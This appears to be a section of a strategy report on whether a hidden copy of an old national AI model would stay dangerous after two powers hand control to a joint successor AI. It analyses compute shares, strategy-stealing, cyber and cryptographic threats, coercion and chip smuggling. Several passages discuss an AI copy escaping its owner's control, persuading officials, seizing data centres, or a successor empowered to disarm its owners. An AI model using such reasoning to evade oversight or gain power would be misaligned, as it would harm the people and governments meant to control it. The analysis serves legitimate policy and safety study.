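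A stronger system may help most with defence against the copy. Ordinary security work never finishes because attackers keep getting better, but a model that nobody is improving, on a fixed number of chips, can find only so many of the weaknesses in a computer network. A more able system with 400 times the compute should find most of the same weaknesses earlier and repair them. The copy's owner would then be in much the same position as the Pentagon described for Russia under New START, able to add to its forces without gaining anything important.

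The repairs still have to be installed, and hospitals and water companies rarely update their old equipment. A government might also resist letting a half-foreign AI rewrite the software in its power stations. The copy would be most dangerous in the first weeks, when the successor's lead is small and the repairs have hardly started. The argument that the copy is negligible is therefore much stronger several years after the handover than on the day it happens.

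### A comment about 100,000 chips

In July 2026 a reader of *AI 2040* asked on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, why the two powers in the story, if they could agree on so much, did not also destroy a large part of the world's AI chips, along with the factories and specialised machines that make them. A member of the scenario's team replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better. The drawback, they said, was that a covert project with, say, 100,000 chips would not bring "much geostrategic advantage" under Plan A but might in a world that had dismantled its chip supply.

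The commenter imagined 2040 in such a world. People have learned to live without advanced computers, and talks on restarting AI development drag on without result. Meanwhile, the covert project has made its algorithms ten or even a hundred times more efficient since 2030. It is a few years from fully automating AI research and would probably reach superintelligence a few years later. The commenter did not think it obvious that this would happen.

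The same 100,000 hidden chips matter more when fewer other chips exist. They equal 0.05% of a stock of 200 million, but 10% of a stock of one million. If inspectors had destroyed every chip they knew of, the covert project would own nearly all the working AI hardware on Earth. For the same reason, ten hidden warheads matter more against a rival that has none than against one that has 5,000.

Plan A has no joint successor, and companies and governments keep running their own AI systems under shared rules, so applying the comment to a hidden copy requires an inference. That inference seems fair if the successor takes over most of the compute those systems would have used, but it would be poor if the rival powers shut down most of their data centres when they settled, because that would create the exception.

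The reader who had asked the question was not persuaded. The reader put the chance that spies would uncover a covert project above 70%, and thought that powers serious enough to blow up their own chip factories would then bomb it. The reader also expected an AI that had to build robots and drones from nothing to be conspicuous in a world without them. To the reader, Plan A seemed more vulnerable, because a secret AI smarter than everyone else's could work out how to seize a few percent of the huge data centres and connect itself to existing robots and drones.

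This is a good objection to Plan A, but it assumes that the secret AI is the smartest in the world. A hidden copy would have to take those data centres from a more capable system. The objection still applies if the copy somehow catches up, or if its owner already controls some of the robots and data centres, as one of the two governments might.

### From a share of compute to a share of influence

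Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) makes the best-known argument that a small share of the world's compute would usually mean a small share of power, though it doesn't have to. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, was writing about AI systems whose goals differ from their makers', not about governments that break treaties. The assumption is that for any strategy such a system could use to gain flexible influence over the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources has a comparable strategy that would gain them about as much. Influence is flexible if its holders can decide later what to do with it.

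The name comes from game theory. In games where an extra move can never hurt, the second player cannot have a winning strategy. If one existed, the first player could make any move and then use the same strategy, so both would be sure to win, which is impossible.

Christiano needed the assumption for an argument by another researcher, Jessica Taylor, who used symmetry to infer influence from resources. On the figures above, the world's compute can be treated as 400 blocks of 500,000 H100-equivalents, with the hidden copy running on one of them. If every other block can do whatever the hidden one can do, there is no reason to expect the hidden one to get more than an equal share of influence, which is 1/400 or 0.25%. It may well get less, because the other 399 are working together and running a better model.

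Christiano meant this as an assumption for the sake of argument. Wei Dai commented that it often served more as a goal to work toward, and Christiano agreed that the goal could use its own name. Reading it as a goal suits a joint successor, whose designers could help make the assumption true or false.

Christiano also listed ways the assumption could fail, several of which would favour a small hidden party. Threats are probably the most serious. Taylor's argument requires a contest in which one side's loss is always the other's gain, so that nobody benefits from destruction. Real conflicts can leave everyone worse off, and a party that can credibly threaten this can demand more than its resources would otherwise bring. Suppose the copy's owner holds 0.25% of the compute but could do damage worth 10% of everything the two powers have. A victim who believed the threat might rationally give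 up as much as 10% to avoid it, 40 times the owner's share. The copy's share of compute does not settle whether an outdated model could do that much damage.

Simple goals are another exception. An AI or an institution is easier to build for a purpose that people can check, and people cooperate more easily on such a purpose. "Give our country the advantage" is about as simple as political goals get. The successor has to pursue a compromise between two powers that disagree about what the compromise means, and it will use some of its compute to work that out.

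Some of Christiano's other exceptions depend on human weakness. People are physically fragile and need to stay alive to decide what they want, while an AI doesn't need them to survive. This difference gives little advantage to a government that also has a population to protect, but it could help a copy that had escaped its owner's control. People are also open to persuasion, so a hidden copy might gain more by persuading a few officials than by attacking a network. In the comments, Christiano added that people may hand their resources to an AI with the wrong goals because it seems like a good idea at the time.

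A cheater could also gain from being patient, because an actor that cares more than others about the distant future will save more of its resources for it. Christiano thought this gave the patient actor only a one-time advantage. Dai called that too glib, since a one-time advantage could still be very large.

Dai's main objection was that an AI that respects its users' mistakes will do worse than one that plans freely for what they really want, especially against an opponent ready to exploit those mistakes. Christiano replied that the system would follow what its users would want on reflection, which includes keeping control and gaining useful resources. They did not resolve the disagreement. The objection applies more directly to a joint successor, which might waste much of its 400-to-1 advantage if it waits for two governments to approve each step, while the hidden copy answers to only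 one government or a few officials.

Even if a matching strategy exists, as the assumption holds, the other side may not know when to use it, because the copy is secret. If the hidden party's best plan is a sudden blow that nobody can recover from, the matching plan is to strike first, but a power can't do that if it doesn't know it has an enemy.

### What a share of compute leaves out

The percentage in the table above falls mostly because the successor grows. The copy's 500,000 chips can do as much work in the fifth year as in the first. The falling percentage matters when the two systems compete, for instance to find the same software flaw, but it matters much less if the copy's owner wants something that takes a fixed amount of work.

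The successor may also be running factories, hospitals and most of the world's research, so only part of its compute will go to watching for cheats. If that part is 1%, the defence has two million H100-equivalents on the first day, which is four times what the copy has rather than 400 times. After five years of doubling, 1% is 64 million, or 128 times what the copy has. Growth still supports the view that the copy becomes negligible, but the successor's position at the start looks much less secure.

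Better algorithms could make the number of chips less important. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one participant pointed out that if both governments learned of an extremely efficient way to build superintelligence, each could secretly run many such systems. The copy's owner might then need only a few thousand chips. In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, another LessWrong discussion, someone raised a similar worry, and a defender of the scenario's forecasts replied that there have rarely been sudden breakthroughs that work on far less compute than the leading systems use. That record is somewhat reassuring, but it comes from a period when people did the research. A hidden copy would itself be a capable researcher, and it might concentrate on reducing the compute needed because its owner was short of chips.

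The figure also includes only what the owner has hidden, but the owner is a superpower with an army, spies and perhaps half the say over the successor. Without using much compute, the copy might help the owner pass misleading information to the successor or choose which of its facilities to open to inspectors first.

### A handover designed to make withholding pointless

In 2009 Dai proposed a way to make the handover safe. Two AI systems, A and B, build a successor together before either transfers any resources to it. Each risks handing over its resources while the other keeps its own. Dai suggested writing the successor's instructions so that they depend on which of them has transferred its resources.

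| A transfers | B transfers | What the successor does |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Carries out the joint agreement |
| Yes | No | Acts exactly as A would have acted |
| No | Yes | Acts exactly as B would have acted |

If B holds back, A loses nothing and B gains nothing, because A's resources now belong to a system that behaves just as A would, and B faces the same opponent as before. If the agreement is worth 50 to each side and continued rivalry is worth 40, whoever holds back gets 40 instead of 50. Both therefore have a reason to transfer their resources, and neither has to trust the other.

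The scheme relies on the successor being able to see whether the transfer has happened, which it can do for land, factories and chips but not for model weights. B can transfer its data centres and its model, keep a second copy of the model, and still meet every condition the successor can check. The successor then carries out the joint agreement, and B gets its 50 plus whatever the hidden copy is worth.

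The scheme might survive if the successor kept the condition open after the handover and applied it whenever it discovered a copy. Write v for the extra value of an undiscovered copy and p for the chance of discovery, and suppose that discovery returns B to the 40 it would have had from rivalry. Cheating then gives B an average of

(1 − p)(50 + v) + 40p

which is less than 50 whenever p is greater than v / (10 + v). If the copy is worth 1, a 10% chance of discovery is enough to deter B. If it is worth 10, the chance has to exceed 50%. So a successor that is bad at finding copies can still discourage cheating, provided the copies are not worth much. The handover scheme therefore can't show that a hidden copy is negligible, but it would work tolerably well if other arguments had already shown it.

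B might do far worse than 40. By the time the copy is discovered, the successor holds B's declared resources as well as A's, and under Dai's rule it would act exactly as A would. If that left B with 10, a 20% chance of discovery would be enough to make a hidden copy worth 10 not worth the risk. But such a penalty gives A a motive to frame B. A could gain half the world by planting a few thousand chips and a stolen model file in a warehouse. The successor would have to be very good at telling real cheating from planted evidence, and B would have to believe in advance that it was.

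As in Nitze's test, discovery also has to come before the copy has done what its owner wanted.

### A successor that is free to grow and to act

This view depends on the two governments letting the successor become more capable and add chips. They might well prefer to freeze it at a level they understand. Its advantage would then stop growing, while the owner of the hidden copy could keep improving that model in secret.

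*Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, from the research organisation Forethought, describes how badly a freeze on AI progress could go. "Dry tinder" means the chips and software that pile up while an agreement holds that progress back. A project that used them to secretly start rapid AI self-improvement could have superintelligence within a week and a decisive advantage over everyone else. Others would fear this and be tempted to start first. According to figures in the paper's LessWrong discussion, the process would run 25 times faster than it otherwise would if the deal failed in 2033, and about 600 times faster if it failed in 2040. A year's progress would take about two weeks in the first case and less than a day in the second. A critic there objected that compute is not the only input, because some experiments take a week however many chips are available. That makes a single day hard to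 believe, but a few months would still be alarming.

Forethought considered companies and countries that openly accumulate chips. A hidden copy running on 500,000 chips has much less computing power to use. Its owner would probably have to divert chips from declared data centres, which the successor could notice.

Detecting a hidden copy is of little use unless the successor is allowed to act against it. To make the copy negligible, the successor would need permission to enter data centres, cut off their power and repair other people's networks, in the cheater's territory and over the cheater's objections. Both governments would have to grant these powers before either knew which of them would cheat. They may have good reasons to refuse, since neither could easily overrule a system that keeps growing and can disarm its own owners. Some of the treaty's negotiators would probably fear that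 more than a hidden copy.

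## The view that an old model stays dangerous because some harms need only a fixed level of ability

A fixed-threshold harm is one that needs only a set level of ability, however capable the defender becomes. A model that can break into a water company's control system can do so whether the best model in the world is slightly better or a thousand times better, unless somebody uses the better model to secure the water company. The arguments for dismissing a hidden copy mostly compare it with the successor, and that comparison hardly matters for these harms.

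Write c for the copy's ability, s for the successor's and T for the ability that the harm requires. The copy is able to do the harm if

c ≥ T

and s does not appear in the condition. Nobody has an agreed scale for these abilities, but suppose that c is 60 and T is 50. The copy succeeds whether s is 70 or 7,000. The successor can change this only by raising T above 60, for instance by repairing the flaw that the attack relies on, or by limiting the damage with backups, spare equipment or medicines. Both take time and the cooperation of whoever owns the equipment.

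On this view, the copy can be dangerous without winning a war or catching up with the successor. But ability is rarely the only thing an attacker lacks. The copy's owner also needs chips, a reason to do something so destructive, and sometimes materials or access to a building.

### What developers have found in their own models

The leading AI companies already use fixed thresholds. Their safety frameworks call for stronger safeguards once a model has specific dangerous abilities, such as giving a novice serious help with a biological weapon.

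In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Two months later OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, as having reached the "High" level for biology in its framework. Both companies described these steps as precautions, and neither had shown that its model could guide a novice through every step of making a weapon.

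OpenAI has been more definite about cyberattacks. In September 2026 it said that its Astra model had reached its "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would initially get its most powerful cyber abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). In OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The national models that a joint successor would replace should be well beyond Astra, so it seems safe to assume that c exceeds T for at least some cyber harms.

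These thresholds are less informative about a superpower than about a terrorist. A superpower already employs hackers and biologists, and the Soviet Union ran a large biological weapons programme without AI. If a government can already do the harm, a hidden copy only lets it act faster or tell fewer people about the plan.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Some technologies might permanently favour the attacker. The best-known argument for this possibility is *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back, because a technology can't be uninvented. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that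 invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing one through luck rather than careful policy.

The main example is Bostrom's "easy nukes", an alternative history in which the physicist Leo Szilard thinks of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and it turns out that anyone can make a bomb from glass, metal and a battery. In reality, bomb material is hard to produce, which has helped to keep nuclear weapons in the hands of nine states. In the alternative history, secrecy fails because other scientists have the same idea, and governments cannot confiscate all the glass. Employing far better physicists than the bomb-makers would not save the cities, because T is low and nobody knows how to raise it.

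According to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, some level of technology makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and people's motives vary widely. Devastation means harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in global output of more than half lasting over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true but considers it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

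A vulnerability opens when somebody discovers the dangerous method and closes when protection becomes reasonably affordable. If no protection is possible, which Bostrom suggests may be true of nuclear weapons, the world stays vulnerable as long as it keeps the technology. A hidden copy that could exploit such a vulnerability would remain dangerous as it aged.

Bostrom distinguishes harms so easy to cause that a few people with extreme motives will cause them from harms that powerful states have an incentive to cause. A government that secretly keeps its old model has something to lose, so the danger from extremists arises mainly if somebody steals the copy or it escapes. The government is more like the states in Bostrom's "safe first strike" example, where submarines are easy to track and whichever side attacks first survives almost unharmed. A hidden copy would create an incentive to strike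 first only if it could disarm the victim, which takes far more ability than causing a disaster.

A joint successor might also provide Bostrom's main remedies for the world's vulnerability, which are extremely effective policing and global governance. It could then stop an attack in preparation even if nobody could defend against the attack itself. But Bostrom thinks that stopping attacks with the most easily made weapons would take real-time surveillance of the whole world, which two rival governments may be unwilling to allow.

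The economist Robin Hanson doubted that small groups are doing more damage over time. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, on Overcoming Bias, he wrote that nobody had produced a data series showing such a trend with guns, germs, hacking or anything similar, and he warned against basing policy on extreme cases. That is a fair objection to the claim that the world in general is becoming more vulnerable. The worry about a hidden copy is narrower, because it requires only one serious harm that is within the copy's reach and slow to defend against.

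### When more effort starts to favour the defender

An early advantage for attackers may not last. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when both sides of a conflict invest more. Their starting point is a contest success function,

E[S] = F(A, D)

which gives the attacker's expected success, S, for any combination of the attacker's investment A and the defender's investment D.

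Their cyber model concerns "zero days", software flaws that an attacker has found and the defender has not. A system contains N flaws. Each unit of effort finds one flaw on average, the two sides search independently, and nobody introduces new flaws during the search. As long as neither side's effort exceeds N, the attacker can expect

E[S] = A × (N − D) / N

zero days. The second part of the formula is the share of flaws that the defender has missed. With 10 flaws and equal effort on both sides, it gives the following results.

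| Units of effort by each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Share the defender has missed | Expected zero days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 3 | 70% | 2.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 0% | 0 |

When the attacker and defender put in little effort, they mostly find different flaws, so extra searching helps the attacker. It starts to help the defender once the defender has found most of the flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling.

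Their model of a ground invasion behaves similarly. The attacker can mass its troops at a few points, while the defender has to spread out. Suppose the front has ten points, at most one unit can usefully fight at each, and an attacker needs twice the defender's strength to break through at any point. If each army has three units, 1.2 units of the attacking army get through, but if each has five, none do, because the defender can hold every point.

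The owner of a hidden copy would be worse off than these attackers, because its investment hardly grows while the defender's does. Suppose a country's software has 1,000 flaws and the copy finds 200 of them. If the successor has found 500, the copy can expect 100 of its flaws to be usable. That expected number falls to 20 if the successor has found 900, and to two if it has found 990.

The two flaws the successor missed may still be enough. If either would let the copy's owner shut down a power grid, finding the other 99% has not removed that danger. The model supports the view that the copy's options shrink, but the owner needs only one to cause a harm that requires a fixed level of ability.

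The successor can probably do better than the formula suggests, because it could test its own copy of the old model and repair the flaws that model finds most often. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that the defender benefits when the two sides tend to discover the same flaws. The same model can follow different lines of attack on different runs, so the two copies wouldn't find exactly the same flaws, but their findings should overlap much more than those of two independent searches.

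Other assumptions favour the defender too much. Programmers constantly write new code with new flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe recognise this and expect defence to gain a decisive advantage only if defenders can find most of the flaws in their systems and stay ahead of the new ones. Their model also counts a flaw as harmless once the defender has discovered it, although the defender still has to write and install a fix.

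In August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks on hospitals, water treatment plants and other infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The same letter, which Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) also covered, said that AI was giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses that had built up over years. The signatories seem to expect both halves of the curve, with the attackers' half coming first if defenders are slow. (Some of them sell the tools that defenders would buy.)

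The curve does not apply to every kind of conflict. Garfinkel and Dafoe give conditions that are enough to produce it, and one is that the defender can eventually cover every route of attack. They doubt that this is possible against missiles, because interceptors miss and can get in one another's way. If an interceptor succeeds with probability P, and a missile that gets past the interceptors hits its target with probability Q, then the expected number of hits is

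Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

where A is now the number of missiles and D the number of interceptors. Let P be 50% and Q be 80%. Ten missiles against 20 interceptors score two hits, and 100 missiles against 200 interceptors score 20. The attacker gains if both sides grow tenfold. But a cheater with a fixed stock of ten missiles would average only 0.125 hits against 60 interceptors, so even here the defender gains if it alone keeps growing. The average never quite reaches zero.

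Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work, though biology may be where fixed-threshold harms last longest. A successor might design a vaccine in an afternoon, but factories would still have to make it and clinics would have to give it to billions of people. Stockpiles, better air filtration and early detection could raise T or limit the damage, and a successor could help with all of them. It is unknown how well these measures would work against a disease that a very capable old model had helped to design.

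### A weakness in cryptography that is already in use

A recent example shows how long defence can take after somebody finds a weakness. Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026 that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses are mathematical and have always existed. They are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the new US "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics that should also resist quantum computers. The companies told the US government but did not name the algorithms publicly, and they are keeping their methods secret.

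Anthropic had published other attacks in July, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another worked against a cut-down version of AES, a very common cipher. Neither affected any system in use, so a spy agency could have done little with them. But the December findings concern cryptography that people rely on now, so they remain valuable to an attacker until owners replace the affected systems, however good later models become.

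Replacement dates differ widely. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that President Trump signed an order in June 2026 with deadlines for moving to post-quantum cryptography. Those deadlines and the companies' own plans give a rough idea of how long a secret method might stay useful.

| What the attacker wants to read or forge | Planned replacement | Time left from December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
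| The two companies' own systems | First half of 2027 | Up to 7 months |
| Keys for the most important US systems | 2030 | About 4 years |
| Digital signatures for those systems | 2031 | About 5 years |
| Systems at the slowest US agencies | 2035 | About 9 years |
| Messages that somebody has already intercepted | None possible | No limit |

The table assumes that each group uses an affected algorithm, which neither company has confirmed. Some of the dates may also change. The NSA (2026), the American electronic intelligence agency, has since urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up immediately.

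The last row is the clearest case of a harm that no successor can prevent. The NSA warned, in guidance that Matishak and Martin describe, that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information in the hope of reading it later. New cryptography protects only what people send after they install it, so even a better AI system cannot add protection to a message that somebody recorded in 2026. The message will matter less as its secrets go out of date, but some secrets last for decades.

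A successor could shorten the other delays by writing and testing the replacement software, but some equipment needs new hardware, and organisations change slowly. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper based partly on interviews with national security officials, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) judged that organisations would have needed many years to adopt trusted replacements even if these had been available quickly. Anthropic and OpenAI moved their own migration from several years away to a few months away once they had an urgent reason. Part of the delay therefore depends on priorities, which might change if anybody knew about a hidden copy.

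Fortunately, replacements were ready, because researchers who feared quantum computers had spent years developing post-quantum cryptography. In July, the cryptographer Matthew Green said there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes (quoted in Willison, 2026). If the next weakness affects something with no replacement, the delay would be longer than any in the table except the last.

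Suppose a national model had found such a weakness before the two powers replaced it. The successor might well find it too, since two companies have made discoveries of this kind independently, but old systems with the weakness would still be in use. The owner would not even need to keep the model, because it could write the method down and destroy every copy of the weights. A treaty that covered only models would not cover the written method, so it would also have to require each side to disclose what its model had discovered. The hidden copy is valuable for what it can still find after the handover.

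### Threatening to use a weapon that has to stay secret

The owner of a hidden copy might not need to win a conflict if it could gain concessions by threatening harm. During the Cold War, the economist Thomas Schelling made famous the distinction between taking territory by force, which requires overcoming the defender, and hurting the defender until it gives the territory up. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, imagine an AI cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure. They think it could give its owner sweeping advantages even if the victim kept a working nuclear deterrent.

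Suppose that an attack would cost the victim L, and that the victim puts the probability that the owner can and will carry it out at q. The victim's expected loss from refusing is

q × L

and it has reason to give up anything worth less than this, if giving in would really end the threat. The possible 10% concession mentioned earlier assumed a victim who fully believed the threat. With a q of 90% the limit falls to 9%, and with a q of 5% it falls to 0.5%. The victim would probably concede less in either case, because paying once invites a second demand.

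Secrecy keeps q low, because a victim that has never heard of the copy won't concede anything to it. To make the threat, the owner has to admit that it broke the treaty, which starts a search for its chips and could lead to it losing its share in the successor. A software flaw may also become useless as soon as the victim learns what it is, unlike a missile, which a government can display in public and still fire.

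The owner could prove an ability without giving it away completely. It could show the victim some of the victim's own decrypted messages to prove it had broken the cipher without revealing how, but the victim would then stop using that cipher for anything important. Or the owner could use up one software flaw and claim to have others. The victim would have to guess how many, and a successor that could rerun the old model could guess fairly well.

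The owner could prove that it had the old weights by running the model on a problem the victim chose and returning the exact output. A successor with a copy of the same weights could check that output. But this would prove only that the owner had the weights and enough chips to run them, not that it had found anything to attack.

The victim also has to believe that the owner would carry out the threat. The two countries probably depend on much of the same software, and a disease would spread across the border, so the owner could suffer from its own attack and would also have to expect retaliation. The victim can also ask for a month to think and use it to make repairs. An ultimatum is therefore useful only if it expires before the victim can respond, which is Nitze's timing problem from the cheater's side.

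Pruet and colleagues say it is difficult to determine when revealing a secret capability makes relations between states more stable. They argue that a state is less likely to strike first if it thinks it has time to respond to a new AI threat, and that fear of an opponent's imminent advantage makes preventive war attractive. If so, the owner of the copy has little room to make an effective threat, because one that looks slow gives the victim no reason to concede, while one that looks immediate might provoke an attack on the owner.

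The most serious objection to this view may be that a superpower can already threaten to destroy its rival's cities. Nuclear weapons also require only a fixed level of ability, since a country does not need the world's best physicists to use the ones it has. If thousands of warheads do not extract concessions from another nuclear power, a hidden model probably won't either. The model might give its owner some leverage in smaller disputes, where the owner could credibly threaten power cuts but not nuclear war. It would give much more if the settlement had abolished nuclear weapons or the successor had built reliable missile defences, because the copy might then be the owner's only remaining means of causing mass harm.

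### If anyone can use an equally able model

The copy may also be redundant. If anyone can download an equally able model, keeping the old one gives its owner nothing that a rival or a criminal gang lacks. The copy would also be useless for blackmail, since paying one government would not protect the victim from everyone else. This argument concerns only the copy's value to its owner. The world would be more dangerous if anyone could cause the harm than if only one government could.

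The reply probably fails on the day of the handover, because public models usually lag behind the best ones and the hidden copy would recently have been among the best. It can also fail when public models seem equally able, because a customer who pays for a restricted model cannot do everything that the owner of an unrestricted copy can. OpenAI initially limited Astra's strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers, and both OpenAI and Anthropic say they are strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Safeguards are much less of an obstacle when a model's weights are public, because users can retrain it to ignore them.

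Even if a model's weights are public, not everyone has the same compute to run it. A gang with eight chips and a government with 500,000 might have the same weights, but the government could search 62,500 times as much software in the same time. For a harm that takes a long search, the hidden chips would be the scarce asset.

The treaty could also make the reply fail. Two powers that had agreed to destroy their national models would be unlikely to leave equally able ones on the internet, though they could not recall every file people had already downloaded. If they suppressed most of these models, the hidden copy would become rarer and more valuable to its owner.

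## The view that the copy matters as a start for rebuilding a rival programme

A government that kept its old model could use it for AI research, rather than immediately against anyone, so that the model improved itself or designed a replacement. The copy's abilities at the handover would then matter less than what it might become. An unchanged model falls further behind the successor every year, but one that keeps improving might fall behind more slowly, and could even catch up if the two powers had agreed to hold the successor back.

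The work would look much like what AI companies do now. Thousands of copies of the model would read published research, write code, run small experiments and choose the most promising ideas to try on a larger scale. They might retrain the old model on problems whose answers a computer can check, or train a new one with a better design. All of this needs chips, for the copies as well as for their experiments, so the argument applies to a covert project that has chips, not to a copy that is only kept in storage.

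### What the old weights would save

A government with enough secret chips could also train a model from nothing, so the old weights are valuable here only if they save it a lot of time. They probably would. In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, one participant wrote that the American company in *AI 2027* used 4 × 10²⁸ operations to arrive at Agent-5, with its chips working at 30% of their maximum speed. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used in training. A covert project with 500,000 of them would need

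4 × 10²⁸ ÷ (500,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3) ≈ 270 million seconds

which is about eight and a half years. Agent-5 is fictional, and a later project might train much more efficiently, but on these numbers the weights save years of work. They save less if the owner has more chips. Ten times as many would finish the same training in about ten months.

Even without the weights, the training code, the data, the notes on failed experiments and the engineers who remember them would help a government rebuild a programme. A treaty that covers only weights would leave these in place, so a government that honestly destroyed its model could still build the next one faster than the first, as long as it had the chips.

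### How many chips a government could hide

The AI Futures Project modelled how much AI compute China could hide under the deal proposed in *AI 2040*. It assumed that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and does it well, and that the United States applies the plan's safeguards equally well. The project was 80% confident that China could hold between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute when the deal began without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. Its median estimate was about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before subtracting any chips that inspectors find later.

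It is also separate from the 500,000 H100-equivalents available to one project in the scenario's covert branch. That number is part of the story, not an estimate of how much compute China could divert.

No treaty has ever sent inspectors to look for AI chips, so the closest evidence comes from smuggling past American export controls. Epoch AI's April 2026 estimate of this smuggling combines two counts. The first starts with indictments and news reports about chips leaving lawful supply chains, then adds an allowance for undetected cases. The second multiplies the number of dealers inside China by how much each one probably sells. The medians were about 530,000 and 700,000. Their closeness is encouraging, but both counts depend on guesses about how much smuggling goes undetected. For the first, Epoch AI allowed for a detection rate between 10% and 80%.

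Publicly alleged cases of chip diversion alone total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them make up about nine-tenths of that. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, and reporters have questioned why Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, seems to have tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it imported. If the allegations are right, large diversions tend to involve a few big companies. Those companies are worth investigating because catching one repeat offender also exposes its earlier shipments.

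The table sets these figures against the 200 million H100-equivalents in *AI 2040*.

| Figure | H100-equivalents | Share of 200 million |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggled into China through 2025, low estimate | 290,000 | 0.15% |
| Covert project in the *AI 2040* story | 500,000 | 0.25% |
| Smuggled into China through 2025, median | 660,000 | 0.33% |
| What China could divert before a deal, median | 1.5 million | 0.75% |
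| Smuggled into China through 2025, high estimate | 1.6 million | 0.8% |

The scenario's numbers look realistic by this standard, and perhaps a little low. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 was about 3% of the world's AI compute at the time, more than twice the top of the range that the AI Futures Project thinks China could hide. The smugglers had an easier job than a treaty cheater would, since selling restricted chips is legal inside China and dealers there talked to American reporters about their stock. But a cheater would have a government's help, which most smugglers lack.

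The modelling is about China, but the United States could hide chips too. It would have more of them to choose from.

### Why the covert project takes until 2044

The covert project in the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040* has half a million of the best chips, and readers could not understand why it progresses so slowly. One reader explained the problem in a discussion of the scenario. The pause takes full effect in early 2030. In the branch where nobody pauses, superintelligence arrives in 2031, so the covert project begins about a year's work away from it. Yet by the reader's account, the project takes until 2043 to build AI that outperforms top human experts at their own work, and until 2044 to reach superintelligence. The reader asked why one year of work should take more than ten, especially when the plan makes nearly every new algorithm public.

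A member of the scenario's team answered that compute is a key driver of progress and that the project has very little of it compared with everyone else. The team member added that another question is how much the project learns from other people's algorithms, and that this is one of the main reasons Plan A gets most of its progress from adding chips. Kokotajlo also said in an 80,000 Hours interview, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, that the speed of AI progress depends heavily on the amount of compute. Astral Codex Ten reports a similar estimate that even with all of the 1.5% of chips that inspectors might miss, a cheater would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

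A simple formula shows what the answer assumes. It is an illustration and not the team's own model, which has many more parts. Let c be the covert project's research compute and C the open world's, and suppose that the project's speed relative to the open world is

v = (c / C)^α

where α is a number that expresses how strongly progress depends on compute. If α is 1, half the compute means half the speed. If α is 0, compute makes no difference. With 500,000 H100-equivalents against the 100 million that the open world uses for research, c / C is 0.5%. The table gives the time the project would need to match one year of open progress, and does the same for the median of 1.5 million hidden chips.

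| α | With 500,000 hidden H100-equivalents | With 1.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5 years | 3.5 years |
| 0.5 | 14 years | 8 years |
| 0.7 | 41 years | 19 years |
| 1 | 200 years | 67 years |

An α of 0.5 gives 14 years, which is how long the project in the story takes. The match is probably partly luck, because 0.5% may be the wrong ratio. The open world's research chips belong to many companies that often duplicate one another's work, and a covert project doesn't have to repeat all of it.

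In another comment in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, the team says that the covert project would have about 30 times less compute than the leading AI companies had before the deal. If that means 30 times less than each company had, the project could match a year of one company's progress in about five and a half years with an α of 0.5, and in under three with an α of 0.3. It would take 14 years only if α were almost 0.8. The reader's surprise therefore seems reasonable. The project would have other handicaps, such as failing chips and a small staff that cannot ask outsiders for help, but they would have to be severe to explain the whole delay.

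### How much compute matters to research speed

Nobody has measured α directly. It is almost certainly below 1, because some research steps have to happen in order and a second team often rediscovers what the first one found. A critic of Forethought's fears of a very rapid takeoff objected that some experiments take a week however many chips are available. This also points to a low α, at least for projects that already have plenty of chips. A low α would help the owner of a hidden copy, because a covert project would lose little by not having the open world's hundred-millionth chip.

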